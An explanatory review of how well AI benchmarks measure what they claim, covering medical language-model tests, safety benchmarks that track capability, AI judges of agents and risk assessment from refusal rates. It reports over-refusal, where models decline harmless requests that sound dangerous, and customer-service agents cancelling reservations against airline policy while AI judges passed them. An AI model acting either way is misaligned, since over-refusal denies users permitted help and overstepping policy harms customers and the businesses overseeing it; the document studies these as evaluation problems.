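Researchers gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to name the likely condition and choose a course of action, such as caring for themselves at home or going to hospital. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

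The models alone identified the condition in 95% of cases, while people who used them did so in 34%. The models alone identified the right course of action in 56% of cases, and people who used them did so in 44%. People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* traces the 61 points to assumptions built into the test of the models alone. Three experienced physicians wrote the scenarios and four others reviewed them, so each one was complete and clear. The model received it in a single message, and its answer counted as the final decision. The paper relaxes these assumptions one after another:

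| What the researchers scored | Correct condition | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the physicians' description | 95% | |
| Model's answer to a single message from a participant | 83% | 12 points |
| Model's answer after a full conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Participant's own answer | 34% | 30 points |

A developer could close the first two gaps, 31 points in total, with a better benchmark that uses messages from ordinary people and tests whole conversations. The remaining 30 points depend on what people do with the advice. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a short version of the same argument, gives the example of a patient who ignores a model's correct diagnosis of appendicitis, with the same result as if the model had been wrong. The gap may also arise when a chatbot mentions the right condition among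 several wrong ones and leaves the user to choose.

The split is approximate. Raman and colleagues obtained the last 30 points by subtraction, so that figure includes the effects of any other differences between the tests. The sizes of the first two falls, but not their total, depend on the order in which the assumptions are relaxed.

The 61-point fall in accuracy at identifying conditions probably overstates the safety problem, because a person can do the right thing without knowing the name of the condition. Accuracy at choosing a course of action matters more for safety, and it fell by only 12 points. The more serious finding is that the models chose the right course of action only 56% of the time, even with a complete description. Developers who looked only at the 95% accuracy at identifying conditions would have missed this weakness.

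The participants were also acting out a scenario. Someone with real chest pain may describe it better, or take the answer more seriously, than someone reading about it. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. A higher score on the original test could hardly have helped, since it was already 95%. With only three models, the study can't show whether the model that scores highest on its own also helps people most. Test scores could still be useful for choosing between models even if they are far too high for all of them.

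*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* summarizes two other studies that found smaller gaps of the same kind. Hager and colleagues (2024) found that models that did well on medical licensing exams were up to 15% less accurate on scenarios from real hospital records. Abaluck and colleagues (2026) studied health workers who decide which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. With a language model's help, the workers reconsidered their diagnoses and test orders, and their notes got higher ratings. But they became no better at testing the patients who needed it, so the ratings were a poor surrogate for good decisions.

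### A medical exam against hospital records

Most developers of medical language models don't test them with users. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, examined the 100 most cited papers on such models and found that 60% relied on public benchmarks made from medical exams. The most common was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Researchers have studied whether exam scores predict doctors' later careers, but people who can answer the questions have usually also spent years with patients, unlike language models.

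Alaa and colleagues therefore tested MedQA against records from a large academic medical center. Each question's correct answer is a drug or a diagnosis, so they found ten notes per question in which a physician had named that answer in the assessment and plan. They tested whether a model could reach the same decision from the patient's case, then calculated each model's accuracy on the cases that matched the questions it had answered correctly. The last column below is calculated from the other three and does not appear in their paper. Because of rounding, it is accurate only to within a few points.

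| Model | MedQA questions | All patient cases | Cases matched to questions it got right | Cases matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

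For most of the models, exam answers indicated which conditions and drugs they could handle in practice, as the last two columns show. Orpomed was right on 38% of cases when it had answered the exam question correctly and on about 11% when it had not. GPT-4 and Chimera Llama showed little difference. Alaa and colleagues compare the fourth column with the third, find little improvement, and conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict a correct clinical decision. This comparison understates the link because the third column averages over all cases, including those in the fourth.

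The exam was much worse at ranking the models. Alaa and colleagues describe the relationship between exam scores and accuracy on patient cases as modest, but the correlation in their figures is −0.06. GPT-4 failed to answer many of the patient cases, which may reflect caution more than lack of knowledge, but the correlation is still only 0.18 when GPT-4 is excluded. With only seven models, the true correlation could be strong in either direction. The results resemble those for code coverage, which was related to fault detection within a single software system but not to the number of bugs across projects.

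MedQA also has weak content validity. It contains too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Its short case descriptions include only what is needed for the answer, whereas real notes mention many more conditions, drugs and symptoms. Doctors also don't choose from a list of answers, and every model became less accurate when the researchers added more answer choices.

The hospital records are an imperfect reference measure. A physician's note shows what the physician decided, which may have been wrong or one of several reasonable options. Two patients with the same diagnosis can also be very different, and Alaa and colleagues accept that there may be better ways to match cases to questions. They propose that hospitals run such checks on their own records and publish only the results. Developers could then see which benchmarks have been validated, and no patient data would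 leave the hospital.

### Repeatable scores that nobody has linked to harm

A different approach is to score the AI's advice while experts are using it and look for patterns across thousands of cases. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, models this on the study of disease. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill showed that smoking causes lung cancer decades before anyone understood how, and Tempest-Walters argues that institutions could likewise identify risky AI advice without knowing how the model produced it. The paper also cites cholesterol, which researchers could not reliably link to heart disease until laboratories agreed on how to measure it.

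In the proposed system, a language model rates each piece of AI advice as high, medium or low on three scales. Policy alignment is how well the advice follows the rules that apply, such as a clinical guideline. Evidential alignment is how well the evidence supports the stated reasons. Risk level is how much harm the advice would cause if it were wrong.

Tempest-Walters tried this on 19 fictional rheumatology cases. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists had each written a treatment plan for every case, 57 in total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated every plan twice, with identical instructions and its randomness set to zero. On a scale where 1 means the two runs agree perfectly, repeatability was 0.83 for policy alignment and 0.77 for evidential alignment, both above the proposal's minimum of 0.75.

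Even with nothing changed between the two runs, Gemini gave a different policy rating to 9 of the 57 plans and a different evidence rating to 11. For risk level, repeatability was only 0.16, although the two runs agreed on 88% of the plans. Gemini had rated 52 of the 57 plans as high risk, and two runs that assigned "high" at random that often would agree on about 84% of plans. Tempest-Walters expects the risk rating to be more useful where cases vary more in severity.

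The results also raise doubts about the validity of the evidential alignment score. The specialists' plans scored highest on policy alignment, averaging 2.53 out of 3, against 2.16 for GPT-4 and 2.00 for GPT-3.5. On evidential alignment, the specialists scored 1.95, the same as GPT-3.5 and below GPT-4's 2.11. Tempest-Walters explains that the specialists gave brief reasons and relied on evidence outside the guideline, the only document the judge could consult. The score therefore partly measures how closely a justification follows one document, and a hospital that used it to find weak advice might flag the advice of its own specialists.

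Tempest-Walters says that repeatability is necessary but not sufficient, and leaves validity to later studies. Those studies would first compare the judge with human experts, which the trial run did not do, and eventually link the scores to outcomes that institutions already record. The proposal rules out validating the scores by counting how often experts reject the AI's advice. Experts would see the scores before deciding, so a low score could itself cause a rejection and then appear to have predicted it. The link to harm remains untested, and the 19 rheumatology cases could not have tested it because the patients were fictional.

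## Safety benchmarks compared with one another and with capability tests

For most safety benchmarks, researchers have no record of real harm to compare with the scores, but they can compare the benchmarks with each other and with tests of general capability. Benchmarks labelled as measuring the same property should rank models in a similar order (convergent validity), and a safety benchmark should rank models differently from a capability test (discriminant validity). Many well-known safety benchmarks do poorly on one check or the other.

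### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the first large comparison of safety benchmarks with capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including school mathematics problems and multiple-choice exams. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differed most. This sum, the capability score, accounted for 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, reversing some safety scores so that higher always meant safer.

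| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
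| WMDP (cybersecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −0.86 |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so the benchmarks in the first three rows look like more capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability or to the computing power used in training. A developer can raise its score on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

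The study also confirms that the Brier score, which makes up a third of the agent reliability score, depends heavily on accuracy. Across chat models, the two had a correlation of 0.955. The Brier score is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (success rate − confidence)² + average of success rate × (1 − success rate).

Only the first part measures calibration. The second part shrinks as a model approaches 100% accuracy, even if its confidence is poorly calibrated. The square root of the first part had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy.

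A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure something besides capability, because more capable models may really be better at recognizing moral considerations. Ren and colleagues allow for this, and argue that safety researchers should then work on other problems, because larger models will probably solve this one anyway. Either way, a higher score on such a benchmark isn't evidence that the developer did extra safety work. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

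With only 26 models, the moderate correlations are also imprecise. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, shows that small samples can give misleading correlations. One score's correlation with MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20. The correlation between two agent-safety scores was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18.

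Later work supports a dominant general factor in capability tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 10 tests and 156 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews other analyses that needed two or three factors, though in one of them a general factor still contributed to every test.

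### Labels, screening and ranks

In September 2026, Desai and colleagues published a broader comparison that examined how safety benchmarks relate to capability and whether they agree with one another. They ran 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks on 53 language models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, using at most 1,000 items from each benchmark.

They first labeled the benchmarks by concept. They took a short phrase from each benchmark's paper describing what its designers meant to measure, and gave benchmarks with similar phrases the same label. For example, "safety discrimination capabilities" and "content safety dataset" both became "safety detection". For benchmarks in HELM, a large evaluation project at Stanford, they used HELM's own categories where they could. This produced four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and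 seven safety labels (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behavior).

Some labels are very broad, such as "unsafe behavior", which covers a test of knowledge about weapons, a test of sycophancy and a set of questions about the risks of advanced AI. Scores on these three are unlikely to agree closely, so part of any disagreement comes from grouping them under one label.

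Desai and colleagues then removed eight benchmarks whose rankings they did not trust. On four, the best model was barely ahead of the median one. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM's published results, apparently because models gave answers in a form that the scoring program could not match. One of these, bAbI, came with an instruction to answer in one word, but 52 of its 1,000 items required a two-step route, such as "west north". Models that followed the instruction got those items wrong, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

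For each of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they ranked the models by score and calculated the Spearman rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models. Suppose that one refusal test ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same models 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. The squared differences are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated ones and −1 means opposite ones.

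The 48 benchmarks form 1,128 pairs. Desai and colleagues averaged the correlations separately for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels. This follows the logic of the trait-and-method matrix, but without a full grid of traits and methods.

### Which benchmarks agree

Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed consistently, and their average correlation was 0.29 higher than that of safety benchmarks with the same label. Within each of the refusal, safety detection and bias categories, correlations varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore choose a refusal benchmark on which its model ranks well, and a competitor could choose a different one that favors its own model.

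Benchmarks for AI agents disagree at least as much. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares how four of them rank twelve models. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.10 (p = 0.94). This implies an average Spearman correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks, which with twelve models is indistinguishable from no relationship. The four benchmarks cover three kinds of risk, including misuse by the user and attacks hidden in material the agent reads, so they need not agree. But a buyer who looked at only one would learn very little about how the models rank on the others.

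Excluding summarization, capability benchmarks correlated as strongly with benchmarks under other labels as with those under the same label. For example, the average correlation between two reasoning tests was no higher than that between a reasoning test and a knowledge test. These benchmarks therefore show convergent validity but not discriminant validity.

Four kinds of safety benchmark (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior) correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other safety benchmarks. This agrees with the finding of Ren and colleagues, but the average absolute correlation was only 0.04 higher with capability tests.

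The choice of models probably exaggerates the contrast between capability and safety. Nearly any capability test will rank a model with 685 billion parameters above one with half a billion, and such easy comparisons raise the correlations among capability tests. Safety scores may differ less between models and so be affected more by noise, and Desai and colleagues did not correct for repeatability. They did find a gap between capability and safety benchmarks of 0.21 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among the 26 released later, so the gap does not depend on weak, outdated models.

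Refusal and over-refusal had the clearest relationship. An over-refusal test consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and a model loses points for declining them. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between refusal and over-refusal scores, where higher scores mean better behavior on both. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. A developer can therefore raise a model's refusal score by making it more cautious about everything, and readers can see the effect on harmless requests only if the developer also reports an over-refusal score.

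### One shared trait or two

Two benchmarks can rank models similarly overall even though the models succeed on them for different reasons. Desai and colleagues therefore also looked at individual answers, using item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. In its simplest form,

probability that a model gets an item right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*))),

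where θ is the model's level on some hidden trait and *b* is the difficulty of the item. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0.

For each pair of benchmarks, they combined the answers and hid 20% of them. They fitted the formula to the rest twice, once with a single θ for each model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They then measured how well each version predicted the hidden answers by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the formula gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure the same trait, using separate θs should barely improve the predictions.

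| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from a second trait |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal with over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |
| Ethics with capability | 0.012 |

The gains from adding a second trait are all small, and nobody has established how large a gain shows that two benchmarks measure different things. Comparing rows is more informative. A single trait fit ethics benchmarks and capability tests together about as well as it fit capability tests with one another, and better than it fit safety benchmarks with the same label on average. But rank correlation and the gain from a second trait sometimes disagreed about individual pairs. CALM, a bias benchmark, had a rank correlation of 0.57 with a reasoning test that involves matching database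 entries, yet a second trait improved the prediction by 0.063, as much as for refusal and over-refusal.

The gain of 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal is ambiguous, because the formula cannot represent a trait that helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other. Suppose a very cautious model has θ = 1 on refusal and θ = −1 on over-refusal. On items of difficulty 0, it succeeds 73% of the time on refusal and 27% on over-refusal. A single θ for both benchmarks would be near 0 and predict 50% on each, even if caution alone explained both results. Desai and colleagues reversed the safety scores to avoid this problem when they compared capability tests with privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks, but describe no such step for over-refusal.

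*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) supports the view that refusal and over-refusal benchmarks measure a single trait, strictness in refusing. It analyzes eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, and places the refusal benchmarks HarmBench and SORRY-Bench at one end of a factor and OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal benchmark, at the other. The analysis needed three factors, which together accounted for 77% of the variation, compared with 47% for one. Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a responsible model should decline, shared a factor with TruthfulQA, and that factor was almost unrelated to strictness in refusing, so a benchmark's name is a poor guide to the trait behind its scores.

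### A bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but an unbiased model that reads carelessly may do the same. BBQ also contains "disambiguated" items, which include the information needed to answer.

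BBQ reports accuracy, which is the share of correct answers, and a bias score, which measures how far a model's answers lean toward the stereotype. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on the ambiguous items. Only the first shows a bias if, when wrong, it always picks the stereotyped person while the second picks each person equally often.

An earlier factor analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues had linked BBQ accuracy to reasoning, so Desai and colleagues tested whether it belonged under that label. They calculated

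relabeling statistic = average strength of correlation with reasoning benchmarks − average strength of correlation with other bias benchmarks.

The result was 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23, so the accuracy score is closer to reasoning tests than to other tests of bias. The same test on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, gave strongly negative results against each of three capability labels, between −0.62 and −0.52, so the method does not label every benchmark as a capability test.

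The finding by Ren and colleagues suggests that the disambiguated items are largely responsible. Scores on those items correlated with general capability at 0.77, while scores on the ambiguous items correlated with it at −0.37. Desai and colleagues used an accuracy figure that averages the two kinds of item. BBQ's designers included the disambiguated items only as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and others have presented scores on the disambiguated items as safety results. BBQ accuracy was the only bias result that Desai and colleagues found in the release documents for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

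The relabeling test has a weakness, because the other bias benchmarks barely correlate with one another. A good bias benchmark might also correlate weakly with them, and if it had even a moderate correlation with capability, the statistic would favor moving it to the capability group. For BBQ, the content of the items supports the statistical result, so the case for moving it is much stronger than the 0.15 alone would make it.

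In the same test, scores on a second bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, correlated negatively with scores on knowledge tests. Each DecodingTrust-Fair item describes a person's age, education, race and other attributes, and the model predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score depends on how differently the model treats the groups. A model that knows more about actual inequality may predict larger differences and so get a worse score.

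### Scoring format as a hidden trait

Campbell and Fiske warned that two measures may agree because they share a method. The bias benchmarks show this. BBQ and several others each score both gender bias and racial bias. BBQ's gender score agreed much better with its own race score than with other benchmarks' gender scores. If the benchmarks measured the two biases as distinct traits, the reverse should hold. Across all these benchmarks, the average correlation between scores from the same benchmark for different groups was 0.72 higher than that between scores from different benchmarks for the same group. A general tendency toward bias could explain agreement within a benchmark, but it should also produce agreement between benchmarks.

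Desai and colleagues also grouped the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks by whether they used multiple-choice questions, short answers that a program compares with a key, or free responses graded by an AI judge. They used a regression to estimate how much a shared concept and a shared format each added to the correlation between two benchmarks. A shared format added 0.275 and a shared concept added 0.138, both statistically significant. When they distinguished only between AI-judged benchmarks and all others, a shared format added 0.526 and the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

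The second result is weaker than it looks because "AI-judged" and "refusal" are nearly the same category in this comparison. According to the paper's list of benchmarks, all the AI-judged benchmarks were refusal benchmarks, and only one refusal benchmark used another format. A regression can hardly separate two variables that overlap this much, and software engineers use the non-collinearity criterion to catch such overlap. The 0.275 is more credible, because the reasoning benchmarks used both of the other formats.

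The exception among the refusal benchmarks is SG-Bench, which has a multiple-choice version in which the model chooses between a safe and an unsafe response. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of free-response refusal benchmarks. Although this is a single case, it is informative because a model can recognize the safe option without acting on it when a user makes the request directly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends testing both formats for this reason.

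### AI judges that agree with themselves

AI judges also grade many tests of agents, in which the model takes actions instead of answering questions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared several ways of grading 2,160 airline and retail customer-service conversations from an updated version of τ-bench. The benchmark's own program checks whether the agent left the customer database in the correct state. A company that uses agents with real customers has no known correct state to check against, so it may ask a language model to judge from the conversation whether the agent succeeded.

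The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations, but it agreed with the benchmark's program on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the program failed. Im's counts imply that the judge passed about 96% of all conversations, and a judge that passed every one would have agreed with the program on 53.4%. The high pass rate also makes the repeatability less impressive, because two judges that each passed a random 96% of conversations would agree on about 92%.

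The program, rather than the judge, could have been wrong, so two people labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automated verdict. After weighting the sample to represent all 2,160, Im estimated that the program matched the human labels for task success on 82% of conversations, while the judge matched them on 58%. Always answering "success" would have matched them on 57%.

In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent changed the database when it should have refused, for example by canceling a reservation against the airline's policy. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed 6 of them without the policy. With the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the two people had judged correct in every respect. A simple rule compared whether the task called for a change with whether the agent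 made one. It failed all 11 and only 2 of the 55. The rule requires knowing in advance which requests justify a change, and it cannot detect whether the agent made the right change.

The human labels are also an imperfect reference. Im was one of the two labelers, and the other worked at the same organization. Even after meeting to settle the criteria, they agreed in only 74% of conversations on whether the agent had followed the policy. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.31 out of a possible 1. No automated grader matched the final labels on this question better than a rule that always answers "compliant". The agents were older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and newer ones may fail in ways that are easier or harder to spot.

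*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that a judge's errors do not affect every agent equally, which can distort comparisons between agents. One judge accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on which agent had produced them. If agents at these two extremes each completed half of their tasks, and the judge recognized every success, they would appear to complete about 52% and 59%. The study also found that judges accepted failures about twice as often on tasks that other agents had solved as on tasks that no other agent had solved.

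The wording of the judge's instructions also matters, mainly when comparing models with similar scores. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), a judge graded the same responses from six models under 12 versions of its instructions. The rankings mostly agreed, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.89. The safest and least safe models kept their places, but some in the middle swapped. The measured rate of harmful responses varied by 39.6 percentage points between versions on HarmBench's copyright items, which also stood apart in the audit by Stewart and colleagues.

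Replacing one judge with another can have little effect on benchmark results. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of agents' research ability, two AI judges gave the same verdict on 93% of 9,874 checklist items and ranked seven agents almost identically (ρ = 0.96). Desai and colleagues regraded four of their benchmarks with a second judge, and no main statistic changed by more than 0.06. This agreement is better evidence of repeatability than of validity, because two language models may both overrate the same polite but wrong conversation.

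Researchers can validate automated judges by measuring their agreement with human graders and correcting for chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of problem, so the share across the field may be lower. In one study from the survey, a program that searched answers for expected words agreed with human graders hardly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.05). A GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.57, while two people reached 0.84 with each other.

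### Concepts with several parts

Two good safety benchmarks can agree only weakly with each other. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors and midwives use to assess a baby minutes after birth. They rate the baby's heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin color from 0 to 2 and add the ratings. The five signs need not rise and fall together, because the score is meant to summarize the baby's condition, not to measure a single underlying trait.

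Psychologists distinguish two kinds of construct for this reason. In the first, every measure responds to the same thing, as thermometers in one room all respond to its temperature. Their readings should agree, and a thermometer that differs from the rest is probably faulty. In the second, which includes composites such as the Apgar score, the parts together define the construct. A part that disagrees with the others may be the most valuable because it adds information they lack, and leaving it out changes what the score means. Correlations between the parts therefore can't validate a composite. It needs content validity, meaning a justified list of parts and a sensible way of combining them, and evidence that its total predicts something important. Doctors trust the Apgar score largely because babies with very low scores are much more likely to die.

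"Safety" is plausibly a composite of several properties. A model that refuses to help make weapons may still reveal private information, and there is little reason to expect the two tendencies to go together. A narrow label such as refusal is less plausibly a composite, although refusal benchmarks also differ in whether they use plain requests or attacks designed to defeat the model's safeguards. Designers who say a benchmark measures a composite should list its parts and report each one, because otherwise they could use the label to excuse any set of scores that disagree.

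*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The team started with 46,114 conference papers, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts read the rest. Of the 445 papers, 78% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but for nearly half of these the concept, such as "harmlessness", had no agreed definition. In 61% of the papers, the concept had several parts, which Bean and colleagues recommend measuring separately.

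Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the tasks resembled real ones. About 35% compared the benchmark with others for a similar concept, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgment. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, so the figures are better for showing broad patterns than for precise comparisons.

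Designers of new benchmarks could now check agreement with existing ones using fairly little computing. The original comparison took about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors, but Desai and colleagues have published every model's answers and scores. A designer could run a new benchmark on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks it resembles. A resemblance to capability tests would be a useful warning. If it resembled nothing, the designer could not tell whether the benchmark was faulty or measured something the others did not, because none of the 56 is a validated reference.

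## Refusal rates and probabilistic risk assessment

Two safety benchmarks can agree perfectly without showing how much harm a model will cause. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have a similar problem, because the accidents they fear most have rarely or never happened, so they have few outcomes to compare with their measures. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a possible accident into steps, estimates the probability of each, and combines these into an estimate of the accident's frequency and severity. In such an assessment of an AI model, a refusal rate would give the probability of at most one step.

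### Scenarios, likelihood and severity

NASA (2018) reduces probabilistic risk assessment to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is (and how uncertain that estimate is), and what the consequences would be.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces probabilistic risk assessment to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Before then, according to a University of Idaho textbook, the commission had based its rules mainly on experience, test results and expert judgment. The study was the first to use event trees and fault trees on a large scale. An event tree starts from something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from one failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

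Suppose, to invent an example, that a cooling pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail (1 in 100 each) or if their shared power supply fails (1 in 1,000), so its probability of failure is about

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011.

If cooling fails, the containment building still holds nine times out of ten.

| Scenario after a pipe break | Frequency per year | Damage | Expected loss per year |
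|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | $1 million | $1,000 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | $1 billion | $990 |
| Cooling and containment fail | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | $100 billion | $11,000 |

The rarest scenario accounts for about 85% of the expected loss. In the fault tree, the power supply causes ten of every eleven cooling failures, so buying a second supply would help far more than buying a third pump.

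Each input is uncertain. If engineers know only that the power supply fails between 0.03% and 0.3% of the time, the frequency of the worst scenario is anywhere from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year. In a real assessment, engineers give every input a range, draw random values from those ranges thousands of times, and report the spread of the results.

NASA's rules for its own programs describe probabilistic risk assessment as most useful for rare, severe accidents and for chains of events that look minor individually. It has worked less well for software. The second edition of NASA's guide to the method has a rewritten chapter on software risk, but a summary on EverySpec, a library of engineering standards, describes the area as still immature.

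### What a pass rate leaves out

Emergency cooling in the hypothetical reactor works 99.89% of the times it is needed. A model's refusal rate is also a per-demand figure. It doesn't measure how often harmful requests arrive, what happens when the safeguard fails, or how far off the estimate could be.

In January 2026 Yu and colleagues published a review of 210 AI safety benchmarks that looked for each of these elements.

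| Part of a risk assessment | What the 210 benchmarks provide |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | 81% test only risks that researchers have already documented and understood |
| Likelihood | 79% rely mainly or only on the share of items passed or failed |
| Severity | 36 benchmarks grade how serious a failure is, and 14 of those justify the grades |
| Uncertainty | 94% acknowledge it, usually only with a disclaimer |

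A pass rate is a good estimate of a probability only for the test's own mix of prompts. Yu and colleagues also found that 89% of the benchmarks use a fixed set of items and 68% test a single exchange. Only 38% base their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. When designers make up their own definition of harm, their benchmark is hard to connect to other people's records of harm.

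These percentages describe a broad and somewhat arbitrary collection. Yu and colleagues searched conference papers and preprints for keywords, then read benchmarks in batches until new batches showed no new patterns. They counted tests of bias, privacy and ethics as safety benchmarks, though the designers of a bias test may not have meant to estimate accident risk. The reviewers describe their counts as indicative. Even so, few of the benchmarks, 14 of 210, had a justified severity scale.

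### Multiplying refusal rates by request rates

Yu and colleagues propose a simple way to add exposure:

frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that fall in the category.

The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 5,694 prompts covering 314 narrow categories of risk drawn from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. The data on the frequency of requests come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. Its researchers gave people free access to the chatbot in return for permission to record what they typed.

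The table applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024.

| Category | Requests per million | Refusal rate | Requests not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 500 | 97.8% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 1,400 | 95.1% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 7,900 | 84.8% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 59,300 | 80.6% | 11,500 |

The model's refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by only four percentage points, but it would answer nearly ten times as many sexual requests because people make many more of them. All 20 models in the comparison would answer more requests for sexual content than for any other category.

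Yu and colleagues write that the conversion preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but the ranking can change when categories are added together. Claude 3 Opus refuses 84% of the benchmark's prompts and the smaller Llama 3 model refuses 71%, but the four converted categories add up to about 20,000 unrefused requests per million for Opus and 13,700 for Llama, because Llama refuses more of the sexual requests. A ranking by this total would mostly reflect sexual content, which makes up more than 90% of the figure for Opus.

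### Does the converted figure mean what it says?

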